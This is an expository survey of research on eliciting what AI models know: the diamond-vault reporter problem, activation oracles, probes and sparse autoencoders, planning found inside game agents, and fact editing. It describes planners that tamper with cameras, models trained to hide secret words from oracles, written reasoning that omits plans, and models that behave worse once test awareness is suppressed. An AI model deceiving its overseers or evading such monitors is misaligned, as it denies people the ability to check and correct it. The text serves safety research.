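Learning to predict does not by itself teach a model to answer questions about what it used to make its predictions. So even if the machine has worked out that D contains a vulnerability, programmers may not be able to find out by asking it. Christiano calls knowledge that people can't get by asking *inaccessible information*, which *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn.

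In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately many days ahead. They can check its predictions by looking at the sky. The network may have learned something like a law of gravity, but it outputs only positions, and people would have no similar way to check a statement of that law.

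*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, turned this into a concrete research problem. It imagines a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, which people don't know how to operate well enough to stop a thief. A learned model therefore takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner searches over sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

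Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and lead to a predicted video that looks just as good. The model must somehow account for the tampering to predict such a video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, a second system that uses the model's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

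The obvious way to train a reporter is to use situations that people fully understand. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so any tampering would be easy to see. People answer questions about these situations, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The programmers hope it will also be truthful about plans that people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same answers

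At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. Suppose that the model keeps track of what is at each point in the room, while people think only about where the diamond is. A *direct translator* looks through the model's points, finds the diamond, and reports whether it is in the vault. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If h is the model's internal state, v(h) the predicted video and a the actions, then

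direct translator: answer = T(h)
human simulator: answer = B(v(h), a)

T translates the model's variables into human ones, and B imitates how a person reasons. The two reporters agree as long as the camera shows what is really happening:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person who sees the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
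| A thief leaves an empty pedestal in view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it before the camera | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |

The training data contain only situations like those in the first two rows, so they can't favour the direct translator and may even favour the human simulator. If the video misled people into getting 20 of 10,000 labels wrong, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator only 9,980.

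A human simulator would be useless for planning in the vault. Its answers contain only what a person could have concluded from the video, so a planner that scored plans by those answers would be as likely as before to choose one that deceives the camera. With a direct translator, tampering would lower a plan's score.

This is the transfer problem again, since the reporter has to answer correctly in situations where nobody can supply the answer. Christiano and colleagues conclude that looking at the reporter's behaviour probably won't solve it, because many reporters behave identically in training and can then only be told apart by *how* they compute their answers. So although Christiano had advised Taylor to think in terms of predictions, he came back to the relationship between the model's ontology and the human one when he tried to make those predictions transfer.

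### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a possible case in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera, and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will conclude that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

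The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person. It checks for all 100 flaws, so it finds number 9 and matches the operator's labels. But it uses only human concepts. If the planner later finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect nobody understands, this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but then the bad reporter could imitate an operator with that knowledge, and the same problem would arise wherever the planner's model represented something the assistants couldn't explain.

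Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, while a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's representations to human concepts. If simulating a person took 50 million parameters and translation took 5 million, the penalty would favour the translator.

But simulating a person takes the same number of parameters however large the predictor grows, while translation may take more. A predictor that describes the room in terms of solid objects may be easy to translate, but one that uses molecules, atoms or fields needs a longer translation for the same question about the diamond. If the translation needed 500 million parameters, the same penalty would favour the human simulator. The method would therefore fail for the most detailed predictors, whose knowledge people might most want to use.

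A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat. To answer a question, the human simulator has to reason from the whole video, while the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. The penalty can still fail if every question in the training set is easy to settle by human reasoning. The simulator then needs little computing time, while the translator may still have to look up many variables in a large predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the others. They leave open the possibility that, with a cleverly chosen set of hard questions, translation would be the fastest way to get every answer right.

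The counterexamples show that these methods could fail, but not that they usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones with little warning. They think it plausible that even the obvious training method would produce an honest reporter. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that the problem could be solved in the worst case.

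They also have no formal definition of what a model "knows". One of their informal signs of knowledge is that the model computes a feature that reliably goes along with the fact and improves the model's predictions. This roughly combines the requirements that a concept be decodable and that the model use it. No reporter can recover a fact that the model has discarded, as with the parcel robot's vase.

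### Asking in words

Researchers have built systems that resemble reporters for language models. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced *LatentQA*, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a model's *activations* (the numbers in its internal state). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models on a wider range of such questions, hoping the models would also answer questions unlike those in their training.

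An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model it is meant to read. The researchers run the original model on some text and record a list of activations v. They then give the oracle a question with a placeholder word in it, and add v to the oracle's own internal state h at that word:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖v‖ is the length of v, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. The oracle then writes an answer. The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about hidden instructions that the original model received, such as what tone to use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

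Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading the internal state. In another, the model followed a coded instruction but did not reveal it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with such secrets, so these results are some evidence that its training transfers to them.

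An oracle could also answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then reasoning about that text, much as a human simulator reasons from a video. To test for this, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about the facts, which a reader could not work out from the name alone. The oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

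So the oracles did more than reconstruct the text, but they recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. When asked directly, the models gave the right fact more than 80% of the time. But they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, so they may not have stored the facts robustly, and this may account for some of the oracles' shortfall.

### Wrong, vague and missing answers

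Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to say when they are unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes other tests of published oracles on safety questions, in which about half of the free-form answers were too generic to check. It also reports that the confidence an oracle states in words is almost no guide to whether its answer is correct.

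One remedy described there is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. This should remove random guesses, but it would not help with an oracle that gives the same wrong answer every time, as a human simulator would when the camera shows a false scene.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested or in real use. The researchers ask the question with the two options in each order, because the oracle might favour whichever comes last. They average the results and compare the scores for the two answers instead of relying on a single written reply.

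A more surprising failure appeared when Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. One might expect an oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" to become especially good at finding "moon". Instead it became worse. For models trained only on the word game, and to give helpful hints, three kinds of oracle named the hidden word this often:

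| Oracle's training | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| On the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| On a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| On a model hiding the same word | 35% |

The 94% is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues found in a similar game. The tests used different base models, and the secret-keeping models in the earlier test had also trained on a large amount of ordinary chat, which probably made the secret harder to read.

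Bersia and Gaintseva found that simple probes could still detect the missing word inside the oracle. Their other tests suggested that the failure arose in the later steps that turn the oracle's internal state into an answer. One possible explanation is that the hidden word had left a trace in all the activations but was hardly ever the right answer in training, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the secret, although all the oracles did worse on those models. The experiment suggests that retraining an oracle whenever its model changes can create blind spots.

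Even 94% would be low for a planner, because a strong search may find the plans on which the oracle is wrong. These experiments did not test oracles under that kind of search. They also used secrets that the researchers already knew, so they can't show directly what an oracle would do with a fact that no person could check.

Karvonen and colleagues also accept that an oracle's answer does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Programmers could partly make up for this by combining an oracle with interventions. If they transplant "the left square is dirty" into a model's internal state, the model's prediction and the oracle's answer should both change. If only the oracle's answer changes, the oracle may be reading a copy of the concept that the model does not use.

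### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so people can read it without a probe or an oracle. If such a model plans to push the dust under the mat, it may write this down. How much a reader can conclude from the text depends on whether the model uses it to form the plan and whether it leaves out anything important.

*Introduction to inaccessible information* explains why training a model to give explanations may not help. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today because he refuses it every third day. A person may find it more convincing to hear that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and that today is cold. If people reward the explanation they find most convincing, training may produce false but plausible explanations. People can avoid this if they can check the explanation directly, for example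 by keeping a diary of when Bob eats ice cream, or if they have another model they trust to check it.

The essay applies this worry to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Visible Thoughts Project. The institute planned to collect examples of the thoughts behind a text adventure game and use them to train a model that would run the game and explain its choices. The essay argues that such a model might learn to write whatever thoughts its readers would find convincing.

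Programmers can test whether a plan depends on written reasoning by changing the text, as they would change an internal state. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's planner is a language model that writes, "The mat is close, so the dust can go under it." The programmers replace this with "There is no mat" and let the model continue. If it still plans to push dust towards the mat, the original sentence did not determine the plan. If the plan changes, the model uses the sentence, but it may also use information it never wrote down.

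Models trained to keep secrets show that a model can leave out of its replies information that is present in its activations, since an oracle could sometimes recover what these models had omitted. But because they were trained to do this, they don't show how often ordinary models leave out something important. The tests also looked at replies to users, and a model might include more in reasoning that it writes before replying.

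For this reason, written reasoning is better evidence against a plan than for it. If the text describes hiding the dust, the owner has a good reason to reject the plan or at least look under the mat. If it describes only cleaning, the owner has learned less, and less still if the planner has been discarding every plan whose text mentions the mat, because this selects for plans whose text leaves it out.

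## What has been found inside trained systems

A model's written reasoning can leave out its plan, but researchers have found plans in the internal state of some trained networks, where they can read and change them. The clearest example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

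### An agent that plans box pushes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it neither a separate model of the game nor any search code. It takes in the board and outputs a move. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this kind solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that the networks might have learned to plan.

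The board has 8 × 8 squares and four boxes, and the network's layout follows the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan in terms of single squares, and they chose two concepts before looking inside it:

- whether the agent will step onto this square later, and from which side
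- whether it will push a box off this square later, and in which direction

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers trained linear probes to read these values from the 32 numbers for a square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw contents of the board at the same square, so the probes were probably not working out the moves themselves. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to keep its plan for each square in that square's part of its state.

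When the researchers drew the readings as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. The network sometimes started a short route, ran into an obstacle, and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately.

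To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the state of squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to the state of the square where the long route begins. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

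| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked for the agent's route, perhaps because any disturbance can be enough to divert the agent from the short route. They hardly ever worked for a box's route in layer 3, so the 80.6% result there is more convincing.

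There is less evidence that the readings are dependable. The plans still looked sensible in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared during play, but Bush and colleagues present these as examples and don't give a success rate.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read such plans from a very similar network without training any probes. Each layer of the network has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 show parts of a plan. For example, one channel has high values on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They could not label 21 channels.

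The researchers then erased the values these 59 "path channels" had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes.

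The agent's own movement was harder to change. Edits to the movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, still much better than the 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think their edits often failed because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

Researchers could also see how the network builds a plan. The weights that connect a "right" channel to itself copy activity from each square to the square to its right, and other weights let a route turn. These weights therefore contain part of a model of how moves change positions. Walls add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps until the network selects another route.

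The researchers used this account to predict that stronger connections would let the network hold longer routes. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

The researchers found the same kind of channels and weights in four other networks that they trained independently. The Sokoban network's internal structure is much tidier than that of the trained copy of the skull picture, although gradient descent produced both. Its layout probably helped. The designers had given the network one place for every square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for facts about a square, and the network could easily keep facts about different squares apart.

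### Look-ahead in chess

Chess networks are harder to interpret. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a trained network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. They chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead.

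Jenner and colleagues gave a chess-playing network puzzles and replaced its activity on one square at a time with activity from a different position. The squares where later moves of the solution would land were unusually important for its choice of first move. A small probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. This is evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares several lines and picks the best.

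*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that a chess network considered several possible sequences of moves, a sign that it compared them. The network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how it looked ahead varied a great deal from one position to another.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. It examines puzzles whose solutions appear partway through the network's computation but are lost before the output. Someone could therefore read the right continuation from the network's internal state and still mispredict its move.

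In the Sokoban and Leela studies, the researchers decided what to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wanted to find chess concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have, so they used a method to generate candidates rather than choosing the concepts themselves. They then showed positions illustrating the concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions.

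This suggests that AlphaZero had some knowledge that expert players lacked but could learn. However, a grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's move may not be able to say what the concept behind it is, and a programmer would need to know that to write a goal about it. With only four players, we also can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

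Researchers studying a language model have no game board to guide their search for concepts, and the model can distinguish far more concepts than there are numbers in a layer. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, the model represents each concept as its own direction in the internal state, with many more directions than numbers. These directions seldom interfere with each other because only a few are active at once. A single number may then help to represent hundreds of unrelated concepts.

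A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers record many internal states x from the language model and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one from a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)
x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The *encoder* in the first line turns x into z, and σ sets small values to zero. The *decoder* in the second line turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises

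L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z, and λ sets how strongly training penalises each one. A *feature* is one entry of z together with the direction it adds to x̂. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names a feature after looking at the texts that activate it.

The second term can have odd effects. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network represents dirt by the direction (1, 0) and "I am on the left" by (0, 1). The autoencoder has a feature for each of these, and a third feature, "dirt on the left", with the direction (0.6, 0.8). When the internal state is (3, 4), it can rebuild it in two ways:

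(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)
(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

Both are exact, but the first uses two features and has a penalty of 2λ, while the second uses one and has a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the second, in which the "dirt" feature is zero although the square is dirty. A goal function that used only this feature would miss the dirt on the left square. Researchers call this *feature absorption* and have seen it in real autoencoders. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

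Autoencoders also share a weakness of probes. Without further assumptions, they can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the recorded states, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

### Features against plain probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help with the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected features to work especially well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

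Researchers trained classifiers on the internal states that Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, produced on 4,046 prompts. Some of the prompts contained *jailbreaks*, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

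A plain linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

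The autoencoder had also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of on x, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. But this loss can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. If so, even a perfect autoencoder would have no short list of features for it.

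The features also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. One feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of prompt, because all the questions in the data were harmless. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the plain probe's score of 0.999.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that other methods can find such flaws too. They compared autoencoder features with plain probes on many datasets, and the features seldom did better. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" for autoencoders, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard enough on a simple alternative.

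After these results, the DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The results are fairly good news for a programmer who already knows which concept they want, since a probe that takes little compute also worked on new kinds of prompt. However, the probe only had to classify texts that a user had sent. Nobody searched for prompts that it would misclassify, whereas a planner would search for plans that its goal function rates too highly.

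### Detecting a concept and changing it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared how well different methods detect concepts and how well they *steer* a model, which means making it write about a concept. To steer, most methods add a direction w to the internal state while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction, and read as fluent English. The researchers combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. These are the average scores for two versions of Gemma 2:

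| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to do both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Linear probes are close to the best method for detecting a concept but almost the worst for steering. This can happen if a disturbance adds the same amount to two numbers in the internal state, while dirt adds 1 to the first number only. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the disturbance, so its direction is (1, −1). But the network represents dirt as (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the state also lowers the second number, which may produce a combination that has never occurred in the network.

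Even the high detection scores mean less than they seem to. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the model's internal state, scored 0.914, so most of the concepts could evidently be detected from the text alone.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated names for the features, and they acknowledge that poor names may partly explain the poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up by looking for features that were active on posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

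Features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that needs less compute, but less well than instructions in the prompt. They were surprised that also selecting features for their effect on the output made little difference. Good detectors were mostly good at steering too. This may be because an autoencoder detects a concept with one direction and writes it with another, whereas a probe uses the same direction for both. Some of the improvement probably came from using simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them.

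These results suggest that AxBench underestimates features, but we can't infer much from the best 50 matches about any other concept a programmer needs. Jørgensen and Hansen also call steering "controlled damage", because a strong push towards one topic tends to make the rest of the answer worse.

### Different runs, different features

If features were the concepts that a model really uses, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

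Two runs of training autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two runs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the others.

Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would have found, so a programmer who can't find "dirt" in a list of features can't conclude that the model lacks the concept.

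Different lists of features can also be equally accurate. In the vacuum example, one run might describe (3, 4) with separate features for dirt and position, and another might use a single feature for dirt on the left. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way of dividing up the internal state, but not a complete list of what the model uses. Runs agreed more with an older type of autoencoder and with longer training, and less with larger autoencoders.

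### Words that a model is ready to say

A more recent method needs neither labelled examples nor an autoencoder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method relies on the list of words a language model can output, the only part of the model whose meaning we know from the start.

The researchers calculate how a small change in the internal state h at layer ℓ would change the state at the last layer, for the current word and every later one. They average the result over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

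J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The matrix J_ℓ is an average of Jacobians (tables of such rates of change), so they call the method the *Jacobian lens*. To read a particular internal state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own final step, which turns a state into a score for each word:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Norm rescales the state, W_U is the model's table of output weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words on the list are the ones this state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Averaging matters because in any one prompt a state may affect a word for reasons specific to that prompt.

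When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Elsewhere, the top words showed that the model had detected a bug in a program or instructions planted in search results. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in the internal states of a model that had learned from its training to write malicious code.

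Deleting the directions for these words changed the models' behavior. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model had detected the test. When the researchers deleted the directions for those words, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had not before. When they suppressed all the directions the lens finds, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers can also swap the amounts of two words in a state without changing the rest of it.

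This is good evidence that models use some of what the lens reads. But the method gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in its basic form it can find only concepts that match a single word or part of a word. The researchers also report that the lens doesn't read most of what a model represents, so the model may be using the fact that the dust is under the mat even if "hidden" doesn't appear on the list.

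The same calculation is also unlikely to help a programmer find a chess queen in the hidden state of a system like MuZero. It would translate that state into moves and expected rewards, because those are MuZero's outputs.

*J-Space* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that Anthropic had made similar claims before. Anthropic's earlier work traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyming line of poetry. The model represented a possible last word before it began the line, and when researchers changed that word, the model wrote a line that led to the new one. As in Sokoban, the researchers had found part of a plan and could edit it, though this plan covered only a few words.

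### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed a model's weights, so it lasted beyond a single run. Meng and colleagues, who developed the method in 2022, first looked for where the model stores the fact. They gave the model a sentence about the tower's location and added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so the model could no longer answer "Paris". Then they restored the original internal state in one place at a time. The correct answer tended to return when they restored the middle layers at the last word of the tower's name.

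They treated a table of weights W in one of these layers as a memory. The pattern k that stands for the Eiffel Tower goes in, and a pattern that leads to "Paris" comes out. To replace that with a pattern v that leads to "Rome", a simplified version of their edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

With the new weights, W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the tower now leads to Rome. For any other pattern q, the output changes by

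(v − Wk)(k · q) / (k · k)

which is zero if q is perpendicular to k. The real method adds a correction to protect other facts, but the principle is the same. If the pattern for "Rome" has little in common with the pattern for "Eiffel Tower", the edit leaves what the model says about Rome almost unchanged. This would explain why the new fact holds in only one direction.

Meng and colleagues' successful edit is not evidence that they found where the fact was stored. In 2023 Hase and colleagues edited facts at many different layers and found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Each layer adds its output to a state that all the layers share, so an edit in one layer can add enough "Rome" to outweigh the "Paris" that comes from another. Programmers can therefore override a fact without knowing where it is stored.

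### Has a planner used any of these concepts?

The studies differ in who proposed the concept, as well as in what they show about it:

| Study | Who or what proposed the concepts | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | The researchers, in advance | Decodable, used, editable |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | The researchers, after inspecting the channels | Decodable, used, editable |
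| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | The researchers, in advance | Decodable, used |
| Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero | The method | Encoded, and people can learn them |
| Smith and colleagues, harmful prompts | The researchers, in advance | Decodable, and dependable on some new kinds of prompt |
| Jørgensen and Hansen, features | The method, with names from users' tags | Decodable, editable |
| *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude | The model's vocabulary | Decodable, used, editable |

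Methods that propose their own concepts can find things nobody thought to look for, like the question marks in the DeepMind data. But a programmer who has to protect a vase already knows which concept to look for, and a plain probe trained on labelled examples has often worked better for that.

No planner in these studies scored its plans by reading a concept that someone had located. The Sokoban experiments come closest. When Bush and colleagues marked the squares of a route as "never", the agent's own planning process found another route, just as an owner might want a robot to find a way around the hall with the vase. But they had to mark the squares by hand in each level and repeat the edit at every step, and the agent's goal stayed the same.

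Sokoban would also be a good setting for the missing experiment. Researchers could write a search program that runs on a learned model of the game and scores each plan with a probe, for example one that detects whether a box is stuck in a corner. Because the rules of Sokoban are known exactly, the researchers could check every plan that scored well and see whether the probe made more mistakes as the search considered more plans.

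## Fixing the meaning of a model's parts before training

That Sokoban experiment would require training a model first and then finding how it represents the boxes. Programmers could instead decide what the model's parts mean before training and have the model learn everything else from data. Knowing what the parts mean would make the model's goal easier to change. In the hand-written vacuum model, this took one line of code, but that advantage is harder to keep in a model that learns.

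### Transparent priors

In the Arbital article that introduced the diamond problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes restricting which models a learner may consider. AIXI accepts any program that predicts its webcam input, so nobody can write a general rule for finding diamonds in its models. A *transparent prior* restricts the learner, before it starts learning, to models written in a language whose parts programmers know how to read. Such a language doesn't count every program as an explanation, but it can still be general enough to explain any sequence of observations that a computer could produce.

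Arbital's example is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of its causes. A network for the vacuum cleaner might look like this:

```
dirt before, action        ->  dirt now
dirt now                   ->  light at the lens
light at the lens          ->  camera reading
```

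The probability of any complete course of events is the product of the entries in these tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | causes of xᵢ)

Even if a learner builds this network from data without naming its variables, programmers know what the camera reading means, so they can write code that starts there and follows the arrows backwards. A goal can then refer to "the cause of a 'dirty' reading" or, in Arbital's example, the cause of a picture of a diamond. This wouldn't work on an arbitrary program, which has no arrows to follow.

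The code still has to stop at the right variable when it traces the camera's reading back through its causes. The light at the lens is one step back, and the dirt is two steps back. A planner with a goal about the light could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera. A second sensor, such as a scale that weighs the collected dust, would help because the code could then look for a variable that affects both readings. Arbital also mentions a stranger danger for very advanced systems, which it credits to Paul Christiano. If distant superintelligences simulated many copies of an AI, the AI might conclude that those superintelligences were the most probable cause of everything it sees.

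An Arbital article expresses the hope that in a rich enough causal language, the model that predicts best will already contain a category for diamond, in a list that programmers know how to find. The article adds that a causal network might have no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating some other program that represents it.

### A computer made of atoms

One of the article's thought experiments shows how that could happen. Programmers who know about atoms, but not nuclei or quantum mechanics, build a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its models represent a carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects, and can run on any future the agent considers.

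The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't consider a quantum universe, but it can consider a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. Arbital argues that this would be the simplest explanation left. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose that describing atoms that produce the surprising readings by coincidence takes one extra bit per reading, while describing the computer takes 100,000 bits once. After 200,000 surprising readings, the computer hypothesis has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as the coincidence hypothesis.

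The goal function still works as written, but it now counts diamonds in the imagined universe around the computer. For this agent, a diamond in our world is only data in the computer's memory, so it adds nothing to the score. Arbital leaves open what such an agent would do.

The mistake can also be described using the planner's formula, the sum of P(ω | π) · U(ω). An agent that gives every quantum universe a probability of zero makes the same choices as one that believes in such universes and gives them all the same score. By restricting what the agent could believe, the programmers also restricted what it could care about. How an agent could carry its goal over to new physics is a separate problem.

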